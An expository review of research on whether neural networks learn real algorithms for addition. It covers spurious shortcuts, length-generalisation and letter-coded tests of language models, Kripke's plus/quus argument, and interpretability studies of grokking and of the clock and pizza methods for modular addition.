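Another remedy retrains only the network's last layer, which takes less computation. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them to choose an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from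 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with group DRO.

Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have contained the information needed to recognise the birds. Another experiment supports this, using a network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird. The network got only 38.4% right in the worst group when tested on mixed backgrounds. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%.

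This qualifies the findings on simplicity bias, because a network can learn a feature and still give it too little weight in its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with two halves, like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the top half predicted the class perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed, but the researchers could often recover the class of the bottom half from the network's last-layer features. For cars and trucks, the hardest pair, they could not do so with high accuracy when the digit was always right, but they could when it was wrong in just 1% of training images.

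The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. The networks for the two-part images were not pretrained, which suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that standard training produces features nearly as useful as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. The choice of architecture and pretraining greatly affected the quality of the features.

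Retraining the last layer has limits. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data it could help the worst group but left the network susceptible to spurious features. It also only partly corrected the preference for texture over shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted photographs, the network chose shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4% but far below the 81% reached by training a whole network on them.

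A network may contain information that has little influence on its output. A researcher who finds a signal for the carry in a network trained on arithmetic therefore still has to show that the answer depends on it.

### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariance methods can be used without identifying the shortcut. They use training data from several settings to separate the intended rule from shortcuts, on the assumption that the rule holds in every setting while shortcuts vary. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains a model to use features for which the same final classifier works best in every setting.

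IRM does well on a test where a network must tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. In the experiments of *Gradient Starvation*, standard training scored 23.7% and IRM 67.1%. A penalty on large output scores, which keeps a network from becoming too confident in one feature, reached 68.4% without using the split between the two training sets. However, the researchers tuned all these methods on the test setting, which isn't possible when the future setting is unknown.

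Results on more realistic data are mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical form of IRM can miss the intended rule even in very simple problems, and can do worse than standard training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training matched the best of them.

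Newer methods have made modest gains. PACS is a dataset of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Networks train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), standard training averaged 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1% and the newer SAGM 86.4%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its own method, with most of the network frozen, made average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets. But when the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, their method, IRM and standard training all scored about 95%.

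### More varied data and larger models

Changing the data removes the reason to learn a shortcut. The repainted photographs did this for texture, and the mirrored argument items did it for single words, but in both cases someone had to identify the clue first. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether more varied examples could protect against unknown clues. It collected 124 misleading patterns that large models often relied on when answering questions about images. Further training on artificial examples improved the models' answers on patterns they had not trained on, but lowered their overall performance.

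Developers have mostly improved models by making them larger and training them on more data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether this also reduces reliance on spurious features. They used 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Their tests included the CelebA hair-colour task, which has one misleading cue, and UrbanCars, which has two. In UrbanCars, for example, a country vehicle such as a pickup may appear on a city street (the first cue) beside a traffic light (the second). The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

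| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The 4.2-point drop is an average of widely varying results, with 12 gains and 13 losses, so it does not show that size is harmful. Data quality seemed to matter more. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

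Other evidence suggests that scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image network that had first trained on 300 million pictures. It got 55.5% of pixelated images right, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Its copies differed from one another less than ResNet-50's did on those images, but more on images with reduced contrast. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP, an image-text model, is more accurate on combinations of things that often occurred together in its training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models relied on spurious links between a sentence's grammatical form and its topic, but it did not test models trained to reason in written steps.

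These experiments show that a higher average score, even from a much larger model, is poor evidence that a particular shortcut has disappeared. None of them shows how the leading language models of 2026 add.

### Is addition a simple rule?

If training favours simple rules, we might expect it to favour correct addition. A program that adds numbers of any length takes only a few lines, and one that carries incorrectly is no shorter. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that many researchers credit this bias towards simple rules with keeping large networks from overfitting. The simplicity argument is strong against memorisation, since a list of 810,000 separate sums is far more complicated than a table of 200 column sums.

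It is weaker against shortcuts, because the length of the computer program for a rule does not determine how simple the rule is for a network. The same rule can be hard or easy depending on the input format. Suppose a network has to tell odd numbers from even ones between 0 and 99. If it receives each number as a single quantity, the two classes alternate along a line and separating them takes 99 cut-offs, which is extremely complex by Shah and colleagues' measure. If it instead has a separate input for each possible last digit, one weighted sum is enough.

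*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes how a network's preference for simple functions changes with its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its weighted total. For transformers, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence of a bias towards functions of low sensitivity, meaning that changing one part of the input seldom changes the output. This bias could favour the faulty carry rule that looks one column to the right. That rule ignores the units digits when it works out the hundreds digit, so it is less sensitive to its input than correct addition.

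*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes judging how simple a task is for a transformer by whether a short program can solve it in RASP-L, a small programming language limited to operations that transformers can easily learn. When such a program exists, transformers tend to learn a method that also works on inputs longer than those in training. In one experiment, this measure correctly predicted how a transformer would generalise, while a more general measure of mathematical simplicity did not.

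By this standard, ordinary addition is not simple. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that addition has no known RASP-L program and that it is hard for transformers to learn in a way that extends to longer numbers. Lining up the columns is probably one difficulty, because RASP-L forbids most arithmetic on digit positions.

The optimiser may also fail to find an exact rule that the network could represent. Training on multiplication can stall at a partial solution, but some small networks learn an exact rule for modular addition long after they have memorised their training examples.

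Changing the architecture can make the rule easier to learn. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, and more times for longer problems, much as a person repeats the same step for each column. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* found that looped transformers handled longer inputs better than standard transformers did.

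## What would count as learning an algorithm

An algorithm for addition is a finite procedure that gives the right sum for every pair of numbers in its domain. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, a table of all 10,000 sums meets this definition, and so does a network that has stored the table. But no finite table covers all whole numbers, so researchers who ask whether a network has learned to add usually want more than right answers on the sums they can check.

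They use at least five criteria, often without separating them, and a system can meet any one of them while failing others:

- *Correct answers over the whole domain.* The table of 10,000 sums is never wrong from 0 to 99, but it has no entry for 347 + 256.
- *Extension to longer inputs.* A method that ignores carries works on numbers of any length as long as no column reaches ten. It would pass a length test made only of such sums, yet it gives 3 for 7 + 6.
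- *Indifference to notation.* Someone using the faulty carry rule described earlier, which looks only one column to the right, could apply it equally well to letters that stand for digits. The answers would be wrong in the same places.
- *Errors that look like slips in a procedure.* People who can add sometimes forget a carry. A program that looks up sums in a table and now and then miscopies a digit makes similar errors without adding anything.
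- *An internal mechanism that carries out the procedure.* A network may contain parts that add columns and pass on carries, and still give wrong answers because other parts have more influence on its output.

### Plus and quus

Right answers are the easiest evidence to collect. Kripke's argument about plus and quus is the best-known reason to think that no number of them is enough. Quus equals the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument, which in outline goes as follows:

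1. A person has done only finitely many sums. Suppose they all used numbers below 57.
2. Every answer the person gave fits quus as well as plus.
3. If the person meant plus, some fact about them must make this so, and must justify answering 125 to 68 + 57 instead of 5.
4. No fact about the person does this.
5. Therefore nothing makes it true that the person meant plus.

Kripke supports the fourth step by rejecting several candidates. A general instruction that the person has memorised doesn't help, because the sceptic can give its words a deviant meaning too. A disposition to answer with the sum doesn't help either, because nobody has a disposition to add numbers too large to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Kripke also rejects the suggestions that the person embodies an adding machine and that plus is the simpler hypothesis.

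Kripke calls the result "insane and intolerable" and looks for a way to live with the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he proposes that people may say someone means plus if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases.

The argument is about what people mean by "plus". It doesn't cast doubt on arithmetic, since 68 and 57 add up to 125 whatever anyone means by the word. Testing a network requires only the weaker mathematical claim that, for any finite set of sums, some rule gets all of them right and other sums wrong.

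Barman and colleagues treat a model's training data as the finite record in Kripke's argument. Testing the model on longer sums adds to the record but leaves it finite, so they conclude that even success out of distribution does not establish which rule a model has. They consider several objections:

- *Training gives a model dispositions that cover new cases.* They reply that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition.
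- *A suitable inductive bias could lead the model to the right rule.* Transformers can in principle run any computable procedure, so a designer could build the rule in. That doesn't show that a model can learn new rules for itself.
- *A learner can reach a general rule in the limit*, by assuming that it holds and giving it up if a counterexample turns up. This takes for granted that words keep their meaning as the examples grow, which is what the sceptic disputes.
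- *A community's practice settles what counts as correct*, as Kripke proposed. Other speakers go on correcting a person, they reply, but a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. The practice also doesn't explain what ability produces the right answers.

The argument can't show that people follow rules and models don't, because people have also done only finitely many sums. Networks may even be the easier case, because with random sampling switched off, a network's weights fix its output for every input it can accept, so there is a fact about which function it computes. The weights don't determine which function it should compute, but for addition its designers have settled that.

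Finite tests are also more useful than the argument may suggest, because each one eliminates every rule that would fail it. A correct answer to 68 + 57 rules out the original quus. The one-column carry rule is a more serious rival because training could plausibly produce it, but a few sums with long carry chains would distinguish it from addition.

### Adding beyond the training length

Barman and colleagues expect a model that has learned the rule for addition to add longer numbers about as well as short ones, or to get worse gradually. If it has learned only regularities of its training data, its accuracy should collapse on longer numbers. They trained several small and medium-sized language models on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on 2,000 sums in each range of lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

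| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit-position labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Occasional slips can't explain such steep falls in accuracy. If slips caused Lucie's 1.4% error rate on numbers of up to 30 digits, one or two more columns should raise it to a few per cent at most, but it rose to 86%.

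But a sudden collapse doesn't prove that a network lacked an algorithm for shorter sums. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display adds correctly up to its limit and then fails completely. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines two abilities, representing longer numbers and adding them. The last row of the table suggests that representation matters a great deal. The labels only mark which column each digit belongs to and don't help with carries, yet with them accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to 34.2%.

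### Formulas and rules

Another experiment by Barman and colleagues tests abstraction, the ability to replace particular numbers with variables. They took 214 school word problems and wrote a partner for each, with a new story and new quantities but the same structure. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then use its own formula to solve the partner problem, which is about a laboratory selling ceramic blanks.

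Two of the ten models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored 91.6% and 90.2% on the partner problems when asked directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. A test of direct answers would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

The researchers then enlarged the quantities until the biggest in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had the right formula for 191 problems, and solved 181 of those with the original quantities but only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote over 85% of the formulas correctly, but its score on the partner problems fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. The calculation itself is probably the cause, since Qwen3-32B scored 43.5% overall on the large numbers with its own formulas and 45.3% when it received the same labelled quantities and solved the problems directly.

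In a third experiment, the prompt supplied a rule for addition: add the last two digits and the carry, write down the new digit, remove the last digits, and repeat. The models had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Across all lengths, it removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but wrote the right carry in only 49.4%, about what it would have scored by writing the same carry every time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded the growing answer as a row of zeros, then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

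The model had clearly not followed the supplied rule. It may have added by some other method, but its written steps don't show whether that method was good or bad. Oddly, asking for those steps still improved its score on 35-digit sums, which was 26% when it was asked for the answer alone.

All the Qwen3 models in these tests ran with extended reasoning mode switched off, so the results provide little evidence about what the best models of 2026 can do when they write out their steps.

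### Letters in place of digits

A rule for addition doesn't depend on the shapes of the digits. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to test whether language models had learned the rule or only patterns in familiar numbers. Twelve leading models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums of numbers up to about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴). The researchers then replaced the digits with letters, so that in one code 347 + 256 = 603 becomes ihy + ave = eui.

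| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Several models scored above 7.5% with letters, although the paper's summary presents that figure as the highest any model achieved. It is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model on ordinary digits.

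This probably does not test knowledge of addition. The prompt contained the complete addition table for the letters, instructions for carrying and two worked examples, so a person who had never learned to add could solve the problems by following it. A system that can add might also fail the test, as a pocket calculator would because it cannot take letters as input. The test mainly measures whether a model can apply an unfamiliar code many times in a row without a mistake. Letters may also be harder for a model to read than digits, because one token can contain several letters.

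The drop still suggests that the models' skill was tied to notation. A person who can add would probably find the letters slow and tiresome but get most short sums right, and these models had room to write out their steps. The results of further training also suggest this. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on ordinary sums, it scored 97.2% on those and 0% on sums with letters. A copy trained on letter sums instead reached 30.7% on those and fell to 0% on ordinary ones.

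Yan and colleagues also tested commutativity, the property that *A* + *B* equals *B* + *A*. With random sampling off, Llama-3.1-8B got the first order right and the second wrong for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, or 27%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 15%. These figures add little information beyond the models' ordinary accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B is right 83% of the time, so if its errors fell at random, it would get the first order right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of pairs. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-8B.

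In a stricter version of the test, the researchers switched random sampling on, asked each question ten times, and counted only pairs on which the model consistently succeeded in one order and failed in the other. Llama-3.3-70B did this on 1,771 pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B on 25. Random errors would almost never repeat so consistently, so Llama's method must depend on the order of the numbers in some cases.

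Their last test measures how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. They argue that a model following any consistent procedure should become less accurate as numbers get longer, or stay equally accurate. They report that many models instead got worse at four to six digits and then recovered at eight to ten. However, their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show no recovery, with accuracy falling from 95.1% at four digits to 89.3% at six, 83.7% at eight and 79.3% at ten.

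A system could pass all three tests and still add incorrectly. For example, the one-column carry rule gives the same answer in either order, works equally well with letters, and steadily loses accuracy as numbers get longer. Passing the tests therefore does not show that a model has the right rule, although failing them can show that it depends on surface form.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says when tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to addition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who forgets to carry a digit in a long sum may still mean addition by "plus". The answer counts as a mistake only because the person was trying to add.

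This makes a perfect score too strict a requirement. Someone who uses the correct procedure but has a 1% chance of error in each column will get about 82% of 20-digit sums right, 37% of 100-digit sums and almost no 1,000-digit sums. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors in Mohsenvand's test, all on very long sums, could be slips of this kind.

A defender of any model can dismiss any error as a slip, so the claim that errors are slips has to be testable. Slips should occur at a fairly steady rate per column, differ from one attempt to the next, and become rarer when there is time to check. A faulty rule, such as the one-column carry rule, produces the same wrong answer to the same sum every time.

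Some of Yan and colleagues' results look surprisingly like slips in a column-by-column procedure. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55% of letter sums with one to three columns, 9% with seven to nine, and 0.4% with 18 to 20, which is almost exactly what a 75% chance of getting each column right would produce. With ordinary digits, its accuracy fell only from 85% to 60% over the same range, whereas a constant error rate per column would have reduced it to about 22%. So the model may have worked column by column with letters, very badly, and used another method for digits. The evidence is shaky, though, because in another of the paper's comparisons the same model solved 29% of the shortest letter sums and 0.07% of those with four to six columns, which no constant error rate would produce.

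The gap between knowing a rule and using it can also be wider in a language model than in a person. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, cite a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. A model's correct explanation of carrying is therefore weak evidence that it carries when it adds.

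### Understanding as internal organisation

If a model's answers, right or wrong, can't prove whether it has learned a procedure, the remaining option is to examine its internal workings. Queloz and Beckmann argue that saying a model understands a task is a claim about its internal organisation. They reason that people want to know whether to trust a model on a new case, and that they can't learn this from past success unless whatever produced that success is still at work.

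They call language models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts whose states and connections match the structure of the problem well enough to produce reliable answers. The model has to contain this circuitry, activate it and apply it correctly in that case, and the circuitry has to control the output.

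A wrong answer could have several causes. The model may lack suitable circuitry, or the circuitry may be present but inactive. The circuitry may also work from an incorrect representation of the input, be outweighed by less reliable mechanisms, or lack enough computation to finish. In one study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

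Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, or how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, or how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does. A shallow method that always operates can produce the same test score as a deep one that often fails to determine the output.

Internal evidence can also be misread in two ways. When a known circuit is inactive on a case, the model may still have sound circuitry for it, because another circuit may be computing the answer. A model can also use a reliable method even if part of that method is a crude heuristic. Suppose one mechanism establishes only that 347 + 256 is between 598 and 607, and another establishes only that the answer ends in 3. Neither can add, but together they leave 603 as the only possibility.

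This is a useful account of when to trust a model, but its standard is lower than the one for learning an algorithm. An algorithm has to be right for every input in its domain, whereas soundness comes in degrees and applies to a stated range of cases. A model that combines heuristics and is nearly always right on two-digit sums could therefore count as understanding them.

Evidence from inside a model is also limited, because a model can represent part of an answer or contain a mechanism for carrying and still fail on long sums. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with extra information about numbers, after which a simple classifier could read the last digit of a sum from the model's internal state with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%. Yet the model solved only 0.1% of sums three or four digits longer than its training examples. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*,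 Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a few attention components that control carries, each handling carries of different lengths. The model still struggled with long sums, which they attribute to these components failing to take in the whole sequence.

### Criteria for the evidence

The five criteria are not equally important. Having an algorithm for a stated domain means producing correct answers throughout it by a mechanism that accounts for them. Handling longer inputs matters when the claim is about numbers of any length. Handling different notations equally well isn't necessary, as the calculator shows, and slips matter mainly because they might excuse wrong answers.

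| Criterion | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the domain | Every pair checked, or a large sample that includes long carry chains | One recognisable kind of sum that regularly goes wrong |
| Extends to longer inputs | Accuracy that holds or declines gradually on longer sums with carries | A collapse just past the training length, even when the model can line up the digits |
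| Indifferent to notation | Similar accuracy in a new code once the model can read it | Failure on short sums in a code the model can translate |
| Errors look like slips | Scattered errors at a steady rate per column, fewer after checking | The same wrong digits each time, as a partial rule would predict |
| Internal mechanism | Intermediate results inside the network, with answers that change as predicted when researchers alter them | Intermediate results that researchers can alter without affecting the answer, when no other circuit takes over |

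## Modular addition: small networks that learn an exact method

The strongest evidence that a neural network can learn an algorithm comes from modular addition. The task is small enough that researchers can check every answer and work out most of what happens inside the network.

### Arithmetic on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed whole number *p* and keeping the remainder. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. On a clock, *p* is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

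In these experiments, each number from 0 to *p* − 1 is a separate token, so there are no digits, columns or carries, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network trains on part of the addition table and has to fill in the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare this to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables for many operations, most of them modulo 97. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000. It needed almost a million updates to get nearly all of those right too. They named this late improvement "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training after 10,000 updates would have concluded that the network had only memorised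 its examples.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together. For one operation, which combines rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Networks trained on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 had still learned only their training examples when training ended, even with 95% of the table.

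### Addition by angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it also got nearly all the others right. Its method has four steps:

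1. *Turn the numbers into angles.* The network represents *a* by cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The whole number *k* is the frequency. Adding 1 to *a* moves the point by *k*/*p* of a full turn.
2. *Add the angles.* The attention step and the step after it combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the remainder takes care of itself.
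3. *Score every candidate answer.* Each candidate *c* gets the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. *Add up the scores for several frequencies.* The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With *k* = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These add up to 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The network works with cosines and sines instead of angles. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, with a product of 0.20. The sines are −0.97 and −0.43, with a product of 0.42. Subtracting the second product from the first gives −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°.

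The table shows the scores for all seven candidates at three frequencies.

| Candidate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

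With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.62. Adding the other two frequencies lowers their scores, so that every wrong answer scores −0.5.

A single frequency is much less reliable modulo 113. At *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. Five frequencies are enough, though using all 56 distinct ones would widen the gap.

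### Evidence from ablation

A network can contain a pattern without using it, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see how its answers changed. They measured the loss, the error that training minimises. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with 4.73 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

If the network uses this method, its output should depend only on ten signals in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing these signals raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Keeping only these signals in that layer halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not.

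The network follows the method only approximately. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. The remaining 5% hardly matters, because the answer depends only on which candidate scores highest. The network did even better when the researchers replaced its scores with ones computed purely from the formula. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

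These results meet the earlier criterion of an internal mechanism that accounts for the answers.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did without the five frequencies and with only those frequencies. They used these measurements to divide training into three phases.

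| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The angle method develops and the training answers come to depend on it, but accuracy on unseen pairs stays low |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps |

The jump therefore comes after the network has built the method, when memorised answers stop interfering with it. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Memorising thousands of sums requires larger weights than the angle method does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the angle method. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Weight decay can't be the only possible cause, because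 Power and colleagues switched it off for their million-update example. In their other experiments, though, it more than halved the data a network needed compared with most alternatives.

Later work supports the idea that the method develops before it shows in the network's answers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 simpler networks on addition modulo 31, using an update rule that changes the weights by a fixed amount however small the gradient is. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, while every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate last layer to each network's internal features, using only the training pairs. That layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before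 the network did. As with the bird photographs, the earlier layers held useful information before the last layer used it well.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights of networks that scored 0.40%, then built idealised networks with the same positions, which scored 95.8%. But the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes, so the original networks had important parts of the method but not a working version of it.

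### How random weights select the frequencies

Nothing in the task favours 14 or 35 over other frequencies, and different training runs settle on different ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced the choice to the random starting weights. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies.

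At first, each unit's weights are a random mixture of all 11 waves. Training strengthens all of them, but a wave grows faster if it starts out larger and if its position in the unit's input weights already fits its position in the output weights. Growth speeds up as a wave gets larger, so a small early lead widens until the unit has a single frequency. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and proved it for a simplified network with small starting weights.

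A single unit gives a poor answer because its output mixes the right signal with errors that depend on its frequency and the position of its wave. These errors largely cancel across many units. For an idealised network that represents all frequencies equally, He and colleagues proved that the right answer always scores highest and that false peaks half as high appear at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4).

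They also found that their network learned a partial rule before the exact one. At the end of memorisation, it could answer an unseen sum if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order, but it failed on sums that were new in both orders. Many sums in a random test set appear in the training set in the opposite order, so a network that has memorised the training sums can score above chance by ignoring order.

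### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described a second method, the "pizza". They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had normal attention, and others had attention that gave every position the same fixed weight, which makes it harder for the network to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*.

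The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Modulo 7, for instance, the midpoints of 5 and 4, 6 and 3, and 0 and 2 all lie on the line for the answer 2. The lines divide the circle into slices, and the network finds the slice that contains the midpoint. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and those are easy to build from the standard units of a network. The score for candidate *c* is

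|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The second factor is the clock score. The first factor shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. With *k* = 1 and *p* = 7, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 and its neighbours 0.56. For 5 + 1, where the numbers are nearly opposite, the right answer scores only 0.22 and its neighbours 0.14. Adding other frequencies fixes this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. With *k* = 1, 2 and 3 together, the right answer to either sum scores 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.22.

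Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in a real network. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors were on pairs a particular distance apart. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a network with normal attention got 100%. For each of the first network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

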